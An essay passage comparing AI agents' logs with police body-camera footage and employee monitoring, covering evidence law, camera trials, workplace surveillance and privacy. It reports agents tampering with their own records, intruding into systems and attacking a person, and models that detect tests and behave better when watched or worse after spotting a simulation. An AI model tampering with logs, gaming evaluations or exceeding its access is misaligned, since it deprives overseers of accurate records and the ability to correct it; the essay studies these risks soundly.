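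The directive would help the tenant less than this suggests. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the interest on the £1,240 she borrowed to pay money she didn't owe. The association also wouldn't count as the agent's manufacturer unless it had substantially modified the agent. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability, which would have allowed disclosure orders against users of high-risk AI as well, but abandoned it in 2025.

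### When part of the record is missing

A party can mislead a court with an authentic record by producing only part of it. In the US, if one side introduces part of a statement, Rule 106 lets the other side require any other part that in fairness the court should consider at the same time. If Andon Labs introduced Luna's recommendation to dismiss the worker, the worker's lawyer could probably require it to include the leading question that came before it, but only if the lawyer knew the question existed. This is why entry counts and an outside witness are useful even when nobody suspects forgery.

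If the record no longer exists, the outcome depends on when and why it was lost. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party should have preserved electronic information for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and can't replace what it lost. The judge can order measures to cure the harm to the other side, but must find that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information before telling the jury to presume it was unfavourable.

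This requirement of intent would be hard to apply to an agent that deletes its own log. If the company didn't know about the deletion, it presumably didn't intend it, whatever the agent was trying to do. The court could still find that letting an agent delete its own records was a failure to take reasonable steps. That finding would allow only the milder measures, so the affected person could be left without the best evidence or the presumption that would compensate for losing it.

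English judges have more freedom to draw conclusions from a missing record. In *Keefe v. Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a seaman claimed that noise on his employer's ships had damaged his hearing. The company should have measured the noise but never had. The Court of Appeal held that a defendant whose breach of duty makes evidence unavailable risks findings against it. The tenant could use this argument if the association had a duty to record what the clerk saw, but she would have much less to rely on without one.

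How suspicious a gap is depends on how often harmless records also go missing. Let $I$ be the possibility that a lost transcript was incriminating and $M$ the fact that it is missing. Then

$$\frac{P(I \mid M)}{P(\text{not } I \mid M)} = \frac{P(I)}{P(\text{not } I)} \times \frac{P(M \mid I)}{P(M \mid \text{not } I)}$$

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 10% chance that a missing transcript was incriminating, before considering why it is missing. If the association loses 2% of its harmless transcripts but would lose 20% of incriminating ones, the transcript's absence raises the odds from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of about 53%. If the association deletes every transcript after 90 days, the absence of one deleted on that schedule leaves the probability at 10%.

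A short deletion schedule therefore protects a company from suspicion as well as from disclosure, if the company applies it consistently and stops deleting records once it expects a dispute. The EU directive has the same weakness. A claimant generally has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and the manufacturer, but the AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is six months. A manufacturer that lawfully deleted its logs after seven months could argue that its failure to produce them shouldn't count against it, because it had no evidence left to disclose. The claimant would then have to persuade the court to apply the presumption for excessively difficult cases.

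Records can also disappear through neglect, and the people they concern may suffer for decades. Before Horizon, some branches used Capture, a program that ran on floppy disks. Lord Beamish, another campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the Lords in March 2026 that when he first asked about Capture, the Post Office said it had no information. Campaigners reconstructed the details from what individuals provided. When he spoke, the first Capture case was on its way to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing it. The convicted subpostmaster had already died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

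## The comparison with police body cameras

In those lawsuits, the records mattered only after someone was harmed. Supporters of police body cameras hoped that recording would also prevent harm, because officers who know they are being filmed may behave better. A deployer might expect the same from logging its AI agents. Researchers have studied body cameras in at least 30 trials with police, so there is much better evidence about them than about agents' logs. However, the two kinds of recording differ in important ways.

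A body camera is a small video and audio recorder that an officer wears on their clothing or glasses. American police adopted them quickly after protests over several deaths, including those of Michael Brown, whom an officer shot in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014, and Freddie Gray, who died after being in police custody in Baltimore in 2015. By 2016, almost half of US police agencies, and 80% of the largest, had some cameras, according to *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025).

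### Deterrence, evidence and trust

Body cameras can deter misconduct only if officers expect to get into trouble for what is recorded. The camera might also restrain the other person, but neither effect is possible if people forget the camera or never notice it. *Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) cites three studies in which most members of the public couldn't remember whether the officer they met had worn a camera.

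Campaigners wanted body cameras to provide evidence of police misconduct, while officers wanted evidence to protect them from false complaints. Police leaders also hoped to gain public trust. In 2013, the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, identified cameras as a way to restore "dented public confidence".

### What the trials found

The first randomised trial of police body cameras took place in Rialto, a Californian city of about 100,000 people. *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force*, by Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland, reports that all 54 frontline officers took part for a year from February 2012. Farrar was Rialto's chief of police. The researchers randomly assigned officers to wear cameras on 489 shifts and to go without them on 499.

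The Rialto trial became famous because complaints against the city's police fell from 24 in the year before it to 3 during it. But two of those three complaints came from shifts with cameras, so the randomised comparison provides no evidence that cameras caused the fall. The same officers worked both kinds of shift, and they may have carried better habits from shifts with cameras to shifts without them. Anything else that changed in Rialto that year could also explain the drop.

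The result for force is more promising but imprecise. Officers used force in 17 incidents without cameras and 8 with them. The rate without cameras was 2.08 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.91 to 4.78, which includes 1, meaning no difference. The difference was statistically significant on a second measure, which adjusted for how many people officers met. These figures come from the manuscript of *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force*. The journal corrected the paper in 2019, so the final figures may differ slightly.

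*A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019) describes a much larger trial in Washington DC. The researchers randomly assigned cameras to 1,189 of 2,224 officers and followed both groups for at least seven months. They published their analysis plan before they obtained the results. They found no statistically significant effect on use of force, complaints, arrests or court outcomes.

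Officers with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, so non-use doesn't explain this result. Officers without cameras sometimes attended the same calls, which could have hidden an effect, but force and complaints didn't change in either group after the cameras arrived. The public's phones may already have had whatever effect a camera can have. Yokum and colleagues tested this by looking at force at night, when fewer other cameras are around, and still found no effect. Their data on force came from officers' own reports, though, so the trial couldn't detect a fall in unreported force.

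Lum and colleagues combined 30 studies, including both trials. Jefferys and colleagues later pooled 18 American studies of any reform meant to reduce force or complaints. Only ten of the 18 studied cameras, so the pooled averages are weak evidence about cameras alone.

| Evidence | Effect on force (95% interval) | Effect on complaints (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Rialto | 8 incidents with cameras, 17 without | 2 with cameras, 1 without |
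| Washington DC, per 1,000 officers a year | 74 more (97 fewer to 245 more) | 57 more (23 fewer to 137 more) |
| Lum and colleagues | 6.8% lower (19.5% lower to 7.9% higher) | 16.6% lower (30.0% to 0.7% lower) |
| Jefferys and colleagues, all reforms | 11% lower (25% lower to 5% higher) | 18% lower (39% lower to 12% higher) |

Cameras probably reduce complaints. A New York trial with 3,889 officers, *Body-worn Cameras, Lawful Police Stops, and NYPD Officer Compliance*, found 21% fewer complaints against officers who wore them. Officers may have behaved better, but people may also have decided not to complain because the footage would embarrass them or seem too mild. Any effect on the use of force is probably small on average, although officers with and without cameras mixed in most of the studies, which tends to make a real effect look smaller.

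Studies so far haven't confirmed the hope that cameras would provide better evidence, either. The College of Policing's *Body-worn cameras* (2021), updated in October 2026, summarises a 2023 review by Petersen and Lu of 12 studies of criminal case outcomes. Cameras had no significant overall effect on charging, guilty pleas or convictions. Most of the studies couldn't establish whether officers had captured relevant footage or whether anyone had used it in the case, so the footage might have been useless, or prosecutors might rarely have looked at it. Lum and colleagues found that the research hadn't addressed whether cameras improve accountability or relations between police and the public.

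### Who controls the recorder

An officer can usually switch a body camera on and off, which may explain why results vary so much between police forces. *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) examined ten trials with 2,122 officers. Officers on camera shifts had instructions to film every encounter from the moment they left the car, and the researchers used camera data to check whether they did. They counted a camera shift with no footage as a breach, as well as a control shift with even one minute of footage.

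In the three trials where officers followed the instructions on when to film, use of force was 37% lower on camera shifts than on control shifts. Where officers kept cameras off during control shifts but chose when to film during camera shifts, use of force was 71% higher on camera shifts. Where officers ignored the instructions on both kinds of shift, use of force did not differ between them.

These figures are less conclusive than they look. The researchers randomly assigned shifts but had no control over which police forces followed the instructions, and forces that didn't follow them may differ in other ways. Each group also had only three or four trials. An officer who chose to film a struggle might have felt obliged to report it, which would increase recorded force even if actual force hadn't changed.

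Lum and colleagues found the same pattern. Force was 16% lower where officers had little or no discretion and 22% higher where they had a lot. The trend was statistically significant, but neither figure was on its own. Their review includes the same ten trials, so it is only partly independent support. In the five studies where officers complied best with the researchers' instructions, force was a statistically significant 29% lower.

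An AI agent normally can't switch off its own log the way a police officer can switch off a body camera. The harness writes the log, and the deployer decides what goes into it. This prevents the agent from stopping the recording before it does something wrong, but the deployer can still choose what to leave out, and it has its own interest in the outcome. If the housing association saved transcripts only for runs that staff considered unusual, it would have no transcript for the arrears letter, because that run looked normal at the time. The obvious remedy is to record every run automatically.

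The association could also use the researchers' check by confirming that every letter the mailing company sent has a matching transcript, just as every camera shift should have some footage. This would also catch some of the rarer cases where an agent interferes with its own record, as some of OpenAI's agents did before and during the attack on Hugging Face.

### What the recording leaves out of view

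A body camera points away from the officer wearing it, so viewers see the suspect's face and hands but usually only glimpses of the officer's own movements. An agent's transcript is also recorded from the actor's position. When an agent writes to a tenant about rent, the transcript contains the rent account the model received and the letter it wrote, but nothing about the tenant opening the letter.

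A camera's position can change how viewers judge an officer's actions. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera footage* (Turner, Caruso and colleagues, 2019) reports eight experiments with 2,119 participants, who saw the same incident from either a body camera or a dashboard camera, which films the officer from outside. Those who watched the body camera video judged the officer's action to be less intentional, partly because they saw less of the officer.

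Playback speed also affects how viewers judge intent. *Slow motion increases perceived intent* (Caruso, Burns and Converse, 2016) used surveillance footage of a real killing and replays of violent contact in American football. People who watched in slow motion thought the act more intentional, partly because they felt the person had had more time to act. This happened even when they knew how much time had really passed. Showing the video at both speeds reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

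Viewers can also disagree about the same video at the same speed. In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), the US Supreme Court relied on footage of a car chase to rule that no reasonable jury could find a police officer at fault for ramming a fleeing driver's car, which left the driver paralysed. *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* (Kahan, Hoffman and Braman, 2009) reports that most of the 1,350 Americans shown the footage agreed with the Court, but a substantial minority didn't, and those who disagreed were more likely to be Black, poorer or politically liberal.

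In a later experiment, *They Saw a Protest* (2012), Kahan and colleagues showed 202 people the same film of a demonstration. They told some participants that it took place outside an abortion clinic and others that it took place outside a military recruitment centre. Participants' political values, combined with what they had been told, affected whether they saw the demonstrators blocking and threatening people or only speaking.

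All of these experiments used video of people, so applying them to agents' transcripts is an inference, and some of it is quite speculative:

- **Visibility.** The model's words fill a transcript, while the clerk appears as one line and whoever designed the approval screen doesn't appear at all. If visibility affects readers as it affects viewers, they may attribute too much of the letter to the agent and too little to the people around it.
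- **Speed.** A model might produce the second draft a few seconds after the refusal. A judge could spend ten minutes on those few lines, and the rewording could then look more calculated than it was. Printing the time between steps would help, though probably not completely.
- **Prior beliefs.** A reader who thinks AI systems are deceptive may read "a reminder that explains the possible consequences" as a trick, and a reader who thinks of them as simple tools may read it as clumsy drafting. Investigators could have two people classify the passage separately, before either learns what happened to the tenant.

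Transcripts do have one advantage. Footage never includes an officer's thoughts, whereas a transcript may include several paragraphs of reasoning, however imperfect.

### Whether the recorded party can answer for the act

After an incident, investigators can play the footage to the officer and ask what they saw and why they acted. The officer may lie or misremember, but can also point out something the camera missed. The force can then dismiss the officer, and a court can imprison them. These consequences can deter misconduct only if the officer knows about them in advance.

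Asking the agent about the letter a month later is much less useful. A new run of the model has no memory of the old one unless someone gives it the transcript, and then it can only interpret the transcript, much like any other reader. Investigators can instead re-run the agent under the same conditions, which is impossible with an officer.

Punishment has no clear equivalent either. The association could stop using the agent that wrote the letter, and the developer could retrain the model, but neither would deter the agent as prison might deter an officer, because it has no career or liberty to lose. Retraining may change how later versions behave, but penalising what the model writes may only hide the problem.

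Logs can still deter the people responsible for the agent. A company that expects a regulator to read its logs has a reason to test its approval screen before it sends thousands of letters. The body camera trials provide little evidence about this effect, because they compared officers within the same force and didn't examine how managers responded to the footage.

### Whether behaviour changes under observation

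The trials suggest that, on average, officers who know they are being filmed behave much as they did before. Language models, by contrast, sometimes write that they may be in a test, and researchers have found that treating a situation as a test can change what they do.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Apollo Research and OpenAI (2025) trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to consider a set of rules against deception before acting. The rate of covert actions, such as secretly withholding information that mattered to the task, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the models' reasoning to strengthen that belief, and more common when they weakened it. Some of the improvement may therefore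 have come from the models recognising the tests.

Anthropic encountered a similar problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose 2025 system card reports that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. When Anthropic suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some cases. A suspicion of being tested can thus influence a model even if the model doesn't write it down.

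A simple example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of runs when it believes it is in a test and in 10% when it believes the run is real. If it recognises 80% of tests, the rate that its developer measures is

$$0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 2.8\%$$

A deployer would see a rate of 10%, assuming the model always recognises real use, which is more than three times as high.

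An agent's suspicion that it is in a simulation can also make its behaviour worse. In Anthropic's artificial hacking exercise, two newer models took severely harmful actions only after they recognised the simulation. An agent that mistook a real system for a simulation could cause damage. A police officer who mistook a real arrest for a training exercise might do the same, but people rarely make that mistake.

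Deployers can record every run, though, so the agent may not be able to tell from the existence of a log whether a particular run is a test. Records of ordinary use are valuable because they can show what the agent does when it has little reason to think it is being evaluated. This is another reason for deployers not to mention monitoring in the agent's instructions.

### What one record says about other copies

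Police officers in the same department differ in temperament, experience and training, so body camera footage of one using too much force is only weak evidence about another. Copies of an agent with the same model, instructions and tools are much more alike. If one copy misreads "620.00 CR" as a charge, the association should suspect that others have done so too.

The inference has limits, because the same model can act differently on the same input, as the re-runs of Anthropic's internal model showed. Copies can also diverge if they keep memory files or if a provider updates the model without changing its name. A problem in one transcript is best treated as a reason to check the others, and re-runs can then help estimate how often it occurs.

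The similarity between copies of an agent also makes mistakes more dangerous. If 1,000 clerks each wrote one arrears letter, most would probably understand an ordinary credit entry and their mistakes would vary, but 1,000 copies of the agent could make the same mistake on the same night. But correcting the account display once could fix the mistake for every copy, whereas a police force has to retrain its officers individually.

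### Control over release

The comparison with body cameras is closest on who decides whether anyone sees the record. In October 2014, a Chicago police officer, Jason Van Dyke, shot 17-year-old Laquan McDonald 16 times. Officers reported that McDonald had come towards them with a knife, but video from a police dashboard camera showed him walking away. The city released the video 400 days after the shooting, and only because a judge ordered it to. Prosecutors charged Van Dyke with murder on the day of the release, and a jury later convicted him of second-degree murder.

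The camera had worked and the footage had survived, but it was of no use to the public for more than a year. The tenant could be in the same position if the association keeps a perfect transcript and declines to show it to her. An outside witness could prove that nobody had altered the transcript, but couldn't make the association hand it over. Even METR and Redwood's investigators published their findings on terms that let OpenAI remove non-public information.

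Releasing either kind of record also raises a privacy problem. Body cameras film victims, witnesses and the insides of people's homes, and an agent's transcript may include other tenants' accounts. Privacy justifies removing details about other people, but not letting the organisation under suspicion decide alone what to remove. The association could commit in advance to giving tenants, within a fixed time, the part of the transcript that concerns them, and to having an outside body settle disputes about redactions.

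### Records that nobody reviews

Most recordings are never likely to get a careful review, simply because there are so many of them. The 1,189 officers with cameras in Washington uploaded about 665 videos a year each, with an average length of over 11 minutes. That is at least

$$\frac{1{,}189 \times 665 \times 11}{60} \approx 145{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

of video a year, enough to occupy more than 70 people full-time. Unless someone complains or a supervisor happens to choose the right video, misconduct on camera may go unnoticed. If officers know this, it could also help to explain why cameras deter so little, although the trials didn't test that explanation.

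Like body camera footage, agents' records can go unreviewed. OpenAI held the evidence of its agent's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal for weeks before anyone there noticed it. Software can search text more easily than video, and AI agents can read transcripts far faster than people, although people still need to check the agents' work.

Reviewing a random sample is a quicker way to find common problems. Suppose the agent misreads a credit in 2% of its letters. The chance that a sample of $n$ letters includes at least one such error is $1 - 0.98^n$, so the association would need to review 149 letters for a 95% chance of finding one. A police force would need to review as many videos for the same chance of finding a fault that appears in 2% of them.

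The association's next step would be much easier than that of the police force, which would have to keep watching videos. The association could search its logs for every account with "CR" in it, compare each balance with the amount in the letter, and write to each tenant who had received a wrong demand.

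## The comparison with employers' monitoring of staff

Companies often describe AI agents as staff. Andon Labs gave Luna the job of shop manager. In July 2024 Lattice, which sells personnel software, announced that it would give "digital workers" employee records, with goals and a manager. It dropped the plan within days after widespread criticism. In January 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, predicted that companies' IT departments would become the HR departments of AI agents.

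Comparing an agent to a member of staff is useful up to a point. An agent that takes over a clerk's work needs much of what a new clerk needs, including instructions, limited access and someone to check its letters. But the comparison can also shift blame onto the agent. If a housing association tells a tenant that "the agent made a mistake", it sounds like an employer apologising for a member of staff, although the association chose the agent, its rules and its approval screen.

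Employers have monitored their staff electronically for decades, and researchers have measured the effects. Some objections to this monitoring depend on things an agent may not have, such as stress or a private life. Those objections still apply to the people who work with the agent, because its log records them too.

### What monitoring does to people

Employers count keystrokes, take screenshots and track locations. The New York Times' *The Rise of the Worker Productivity Score* reports that low keyboard activity could reduce pay and bonuses at UnitedHealth Group.

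Two research teams have pooled studies of employers' monitoring of staff. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) used 73 samples with 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) used 70 samples, probably including many of the same ones. The table gives correlations with monitoring, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

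| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues, 2020 (95% interval) | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 |
| Performance | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | −0.01 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as theft or deliberate slowness | No figure | 0.09 |

A correlation of 0.19 is easier to interpret as a comparison between two people. If half of a group is monitored and stress follows a bell curve in each half, the gap between the averages, in standard deviations, is

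$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}} = \frac{2 \times 0.19}{\sqrt{1 - 0.19^2}} \approx 0.39$$

The chance that a random monitored worker is more stressed than a random unmonitored one is then $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.61$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$. With no effect, it would be 0.50. Monitoring therefore has a modest effect on stress and very little effect on average performance.

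Ravid and colleagues found a slightly larger correlation, 0.11, for performance on a worker's core tasks. But the published version of their analysis, *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022), expanded to 94 samples and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance.

The effect of monitoring may depend on its purpose. An agent's audit trail most resembles what the 2020 analysis calls administrative and safety monitoring, which documents behaviour for legal reasons or to protect people. Across ten samples of this kind, monitoring correlated at 0.20 with task performance. Where employers gave no reason for monitoring, the correlation was −0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Ravid and colleagues also report that stress rose whatever the purpose, but their interval for administrative and safety monitoring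 runs from −0.04 to 0.37 and is based on four samples, which is too little evidence to say whether an audit trail would stress the staff it records.

### Why monitored workers may break more rules

In *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022) report that, in a survey of more than 100 American employees, monitored employees were more likely to take unapproved breaks, steal office equipment and deliberately work slowly. The survey can't show that monitoring caused this, because employers may monitor more closely where staff already break rules. The researchers therefore ran an experiment with another 200 employees. They told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance and gave everyone a chance to cheat, and those who expected surveillance cheated more.

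Mellor (2022), in *Monitoring your employees at work may actually make them slack off*, reported these results under a headline suggesting that monitoring may make people steal more. But the evidence on stealing came from the survey, and the experiment tested only cheating. Thiel and colleagues' article also gives no effect sizes, so readers can't tell whether the difference was large.

Their explanation is that monitoring weakens people's sense of responsibility. Monitored participants were more likely to say that the person overseeing the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. Participants cheated less when the administrator treated them fairly, by being respectful and paying the promised reward.

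A clerk who knows that software checks and logs every letter might similarly feel that catching errors is someone else's job. Thiel and colleagues didn't study people who approve an agent's work, so this is only a possibility. The association could test it by planting letters with known errors in the approval queue before and after introducing detailed logging.

Other experiments support parts of this account. Burbano and Chiles (2021) found in *Mitigating gig and remote worker misconduct* that telling gig workers about a company's values reduced misconduct, but the benefit largely disappeared when workers also learned they were being monitored. *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* describes an experiment in which researchers hired students to identify euro coins. Monitoring improved accuracy only when the penalties for mistakes were harsh. It made the students less punctual whatever the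 penalty, and about 10% of them stole coins whether or not they were monitored.

Thiel and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring can deter specific acts, such as theft by restaurant workers. Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025), in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance*, surveyed 223 employees in China twice and linked monitoring to better performance. By contrast, *A study on the positive and negative effects of different supervisor monitoring*, a survey of remote workers, found a correlation of 0.46 between electronic monitoring and deviant behaviour. The pooled figure of 0.09 is a better guide than either survey. It suggests that monitoring increases misconduct only slightly, if at all, in most workplaces.

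### The limits that workers' privacy sets

The main European case on monitoring staff concerns Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Romania. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), he had set up a Yahoo Messenger account to help clients. In 2007 his employer told him it had monitored the account. The employer had found personal conversations with his brother and fiancée. The company, which had banned personal use of its equipment, dismissed him.

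The Romanian courts upheld Bărbulescu's dismissal. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled, by eleven votes to six, that those courts had failed to protect his right to respect for private life and correspondence. Its *Grand Chamber judgment in the case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) explains that they had not determined whether he knew in advance that the company might monitor his messages. The European Convention on Human Rights binds governments, so the Court didn't rule against the employer. It told national courts what to check when an employer monitors communications.

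The table shows those checks applied to the clerk. Suppose she typed this while the agent was drafting letters: "Can you finish these? I have to get to the hospital."

| The Court's question | In the rents office |
|---|---|
| Did the employer give notice beforehand? | Did anyone tell the clerk that the log keeps her messages to the agent? |
| How far did the monitoring go? | Does the log keep every word, or only requests and approvals? |
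| Did the employer have a legitimate reason? | Does the association need her messages to explain its letters? |
| Would a less intrusive method have worked? | Could it delete remarks that have nothing to do with a tenant? |
| What were the consequences for the employee? | Could a manager use the hospital message in a dispute about absence? |
| Did the employee have safeguards? | Who can open the log, and can she challenge how they use it? |

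Telling the clerk about the log wouldn't by itself satisfy the Court, which held that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". In *Copland v. United Kingdom* (2007), the Court found a breach where a Welsh college had tracked an employee's phone calls, emails and web visits, even though the government said the college had not listened to her calls. An agent log that recorded only names and times, without the words of the clerk's messages, could therefore still intrude on her private life.

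### Whether an agent has interests that monitoring could harm

These protections exist because employees can suffer from being watched and have lives outside work. They can protect an agent only if it has interests of its own, which philosophers and scientists dispute. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in 2024 that some AI systems might realistically become conscious or have morally important goals in the near future, and that companies should start preparing. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks consciousness probably depends on being a living organism, which would exclude current AI systems even if they write convincingly about having feelings.

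Even if Long and Sebo are right, logging wouldn't necessarily harm an agent. The rent agent has no off-duty conversations for a manager to read, and a record might even be in its interests, because it could reveal mistreatment. For now, the possibility that they are right is a reason for deployers to be careful about how they treat agents, but not a good reason to keep fewer logs.

### Discipline and retraining

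If the association disciplined the clerk over the letter, she could explain that the screen didn't show the account. She could object to the process, bring a union representative and appeal. If she kept her job, she would remember the warning. An employer's disciplinary procedure relies on all of this, since a first warning is pointless if the employee can't learn from it.

An agent can object in writing but may not stick to its objection. Luna gave up its proposal to issue a verbal warning after one leading question, though a human manager might also have given in to an employer's hint. A warning given to an agent can also drop out of the model's input, as Luna's handbook did, unless the deployer adds it to the instructions or a memory file.

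The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh wrote about this difference itself, in a passage that Shambaugh reproduces. It said that "a human subordinate can be corrected, retrained, or terminated", and that an operator can do little to an agent except add a note to its prompt. The second claim is wrong, because the agent's deployer could have revoked its accounts, required approval before it published anything, or shut it down. But these measures control the agent and don't make it answer for what it did. Shambaugh contrasts the agent with an Ars Technica reporter who had used AI that invented quotations and attributed them to Shambaugh. The reporter apologised and took responsibility, and readers knew whom to blame. An agent has no lasting reputation to protect, and its deployer can edit or copy it at will.

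A developer can also retrain an agent, sometimes on its own records. No employer can do that to a clerk. It can correct a mistake in every later copy, but it can also teach the mistake. Suppose the agent writes 300 letters, 20 of them wrong, and the clerk catches two. If the developer trains the next version on the letters she approved, the share of wrong examples is

$$\frac{20 - 2}{300 - 2} \approx 6\%$$

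Without her review it would have been 6.7%, so her approvals barely improved the training data, although they made all 298 letters look correct. The developer would first need to check the letters against the rent accounts. It would also need to avoid penalising incriminating words in the agent's reasoning, because penalising them could hide the behaviour without removing it.

Retraining would also turn the clerk's corrections and messages into training material, and their influence on the model would remain even if the association later deleted them from the log. Improving the model's performance is a different purpose from keeping a record for disputes, so the association should decide on retraining separately and tell its staff.

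### Who answers for the agent's acts

Under the English law of vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer took every care. But in 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons wasn't vicariously liable for an employee who published the payroll data of about 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta and not doing his job.

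The law is unsettled on how far vicarious liability extends to AI agents. It requires a wrong by someone else, and an AI agent isn't a legal person that can commit one. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential American summary of the law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A Canadian tribunal similarly treated Air Canada's chatbot as part of the airline's website.

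Both approaches have a disadvantage for people like the tenant. If a court treated the agent as an employee, she wouldn't have to prove that the association was careless, but the association could argue, as Morrisons did, that the agent had gone outside its job. The deployer of the agent that attacked Shambaugh could make the same argument. If a court treated the agent as a tool, that argument would be weaker, but the tenant might have to show that the association had chosen, configured or supervised it carelessly.

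She may not need the comparison, because the clerk really is an employee. If the association owed the tenant a duty of care and the clerk approved the letter carelessly, the association would be liable as the clerk's employer. The tenant would then want the record of the approval, and the clerk would have reason to worry about what else it showed.

### The people in an agent's log

Discussions of monitoring AI agents usually overlook the people who appear in the same records. Much of the association's log is about people, though the association may describe it as a record of the rent agent.

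| Person | What the log may contain | What a reader could infer |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk | Her requests, the time of each approval, her corrections | How fast she works and how often she accepts drafts |
| A colleague who writes to the agent | His questions, mistakes and passing remarks | How well he knows his job, or what he thinks of his manager |
| The tenant | Her replies, payments and reasons for paying late | Illness, debt or the end of a relationship |

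The details that make a log useful in a dispute often also expose staff to monitoring. A manager could rate the clerk using the same approval entries that the tenant needs.

Such a rating could easily be unfair. Ninety approvals in ten minutes may mean the clerk is careless or someone has given her too many letters. The log won't show which unless it also records the size of the queue and any target she had to meet.

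The number of corrections can also be a misleading measure of a clerk's attention. Suppose 2% of drafts contain an error, and errors occur independently. The chance that a batch of 100 contains none is $0.98^{100} \approx 13\%$, so about one clerk in eight would have nothing to correct. A manager who treated a lack of corrections as inattention would blame these clerks even if they had checked every draft carefully.

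The shop workers Luna managed were even more exposed. Luna's transcript recorded a worker's late arrivals and how the agent dealt with them, so it also served as a personnel file.

### How such records can be used against people

Research on workers under AI surveillance gives some idea of how AI agents' logs might affect the people they record. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 domestic workers in the UK, such as nannies and cleaners, whose employers had cameras or speakers with AI features. Some of these devices classify activities or detect crying, so they store conclusions about a worker as well as footage. The workers rarely controlled the settings. Profiles of them could remain on the devices after the job ended, and the agencies that placed them tended to side with employers in disputes.

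The sample was small and recruited through Facebook groups and university mailing lists, so it can't show how common these problems are. But the problem of leftover profiles also applies to agents with memory files. An agent might save a note that a tenant "often gives excuses about illness" or that a clerk "approves without changes". The agent could still rely on the note in later runs, long after the tenant had paid or the clerk had moved to another team, and neither person would know the note existed.

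Employers can also reuse data they collected for a harmless purpose. *The internet of things deployed for occupational health and safety purposes*, a study with 24 participants, lists the risk that employers might use data from workplace safety sensors to make discriminatory decisions about staff. McErlean, Sum and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Solidarity Against AI-Enabled Surveillance*, collected press reports of systems that had spread from one group of people to another. Software for monitoring office productivity was used on people on parole, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to watch its workers and to deter crime by customers. These are preliminary findings from a few cases, but they show that a system's original purpose doesn't reliably limit its later use.

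McErlean and colleagues point out that workers, unlike parolees, can escape surveillance by quitting. The tenant is somewhere in between, since she could avoid the rent agent only by moving out. She also never agreed to deal with it.

### Safeguards

Thiel and colleagues recommend giving employees a say in what their employer monitors, access to their own data, and a clear explanation of its use. They cite a survey in which explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring raised acceptance by about 70%. But people may accept monitoring because they need the job, so higher acceptance doesn't mean they are better protected. A more concrete example they give is Symphony, a messaging service for financial firms, which lets managers monitor conversations only as far as record-keeping and legal compliance require, and prohibits other surveillance without a strong justification.

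German law requires an employer to get the agreement of its works council, which represents the staff, before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. An agent's log would probably count as such technology. An EU directive on platform work, such as delivery driving through an app, bars platforms from processing data about workers' emotional states or private conversations, and requires a person to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to implement it.

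The rent agent is probably not high-risk under the EU's AI Act. But the Act's high-risk list includes AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance. If the association used another AI system to rate its clerks from the agent's log, that system could be high-risk.

The most important safeguard is a limit on using the log for discipline. There is a precedent in EU aviation rules, which generally let airlines use cockpit voice recordings outside accident investigations only to maintain or improve safety, and only with the crew's consent. Pilots can then speak freely while being recorded, and the recording may later help investigators explain a crash. Similarly, a clerk who doesn't fear the log is more likely to type "I'm not sure about this amount" to the agent, which could help both an investigator and the tenant.

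For the housing association, a workable policy might include these rules:

- Managers may not use the log to rank clerks or to search for misconduct without a specific reason.
- They may use it in a disciplinary case only for serious matters, such as fraud or deliberate alteration of records, and must show the clerk the whole exchange, including what was on her screen and how many letters were waiting.
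- Staff who investigate complaints see a code in place of the clerk's name unless they need to speak to her.
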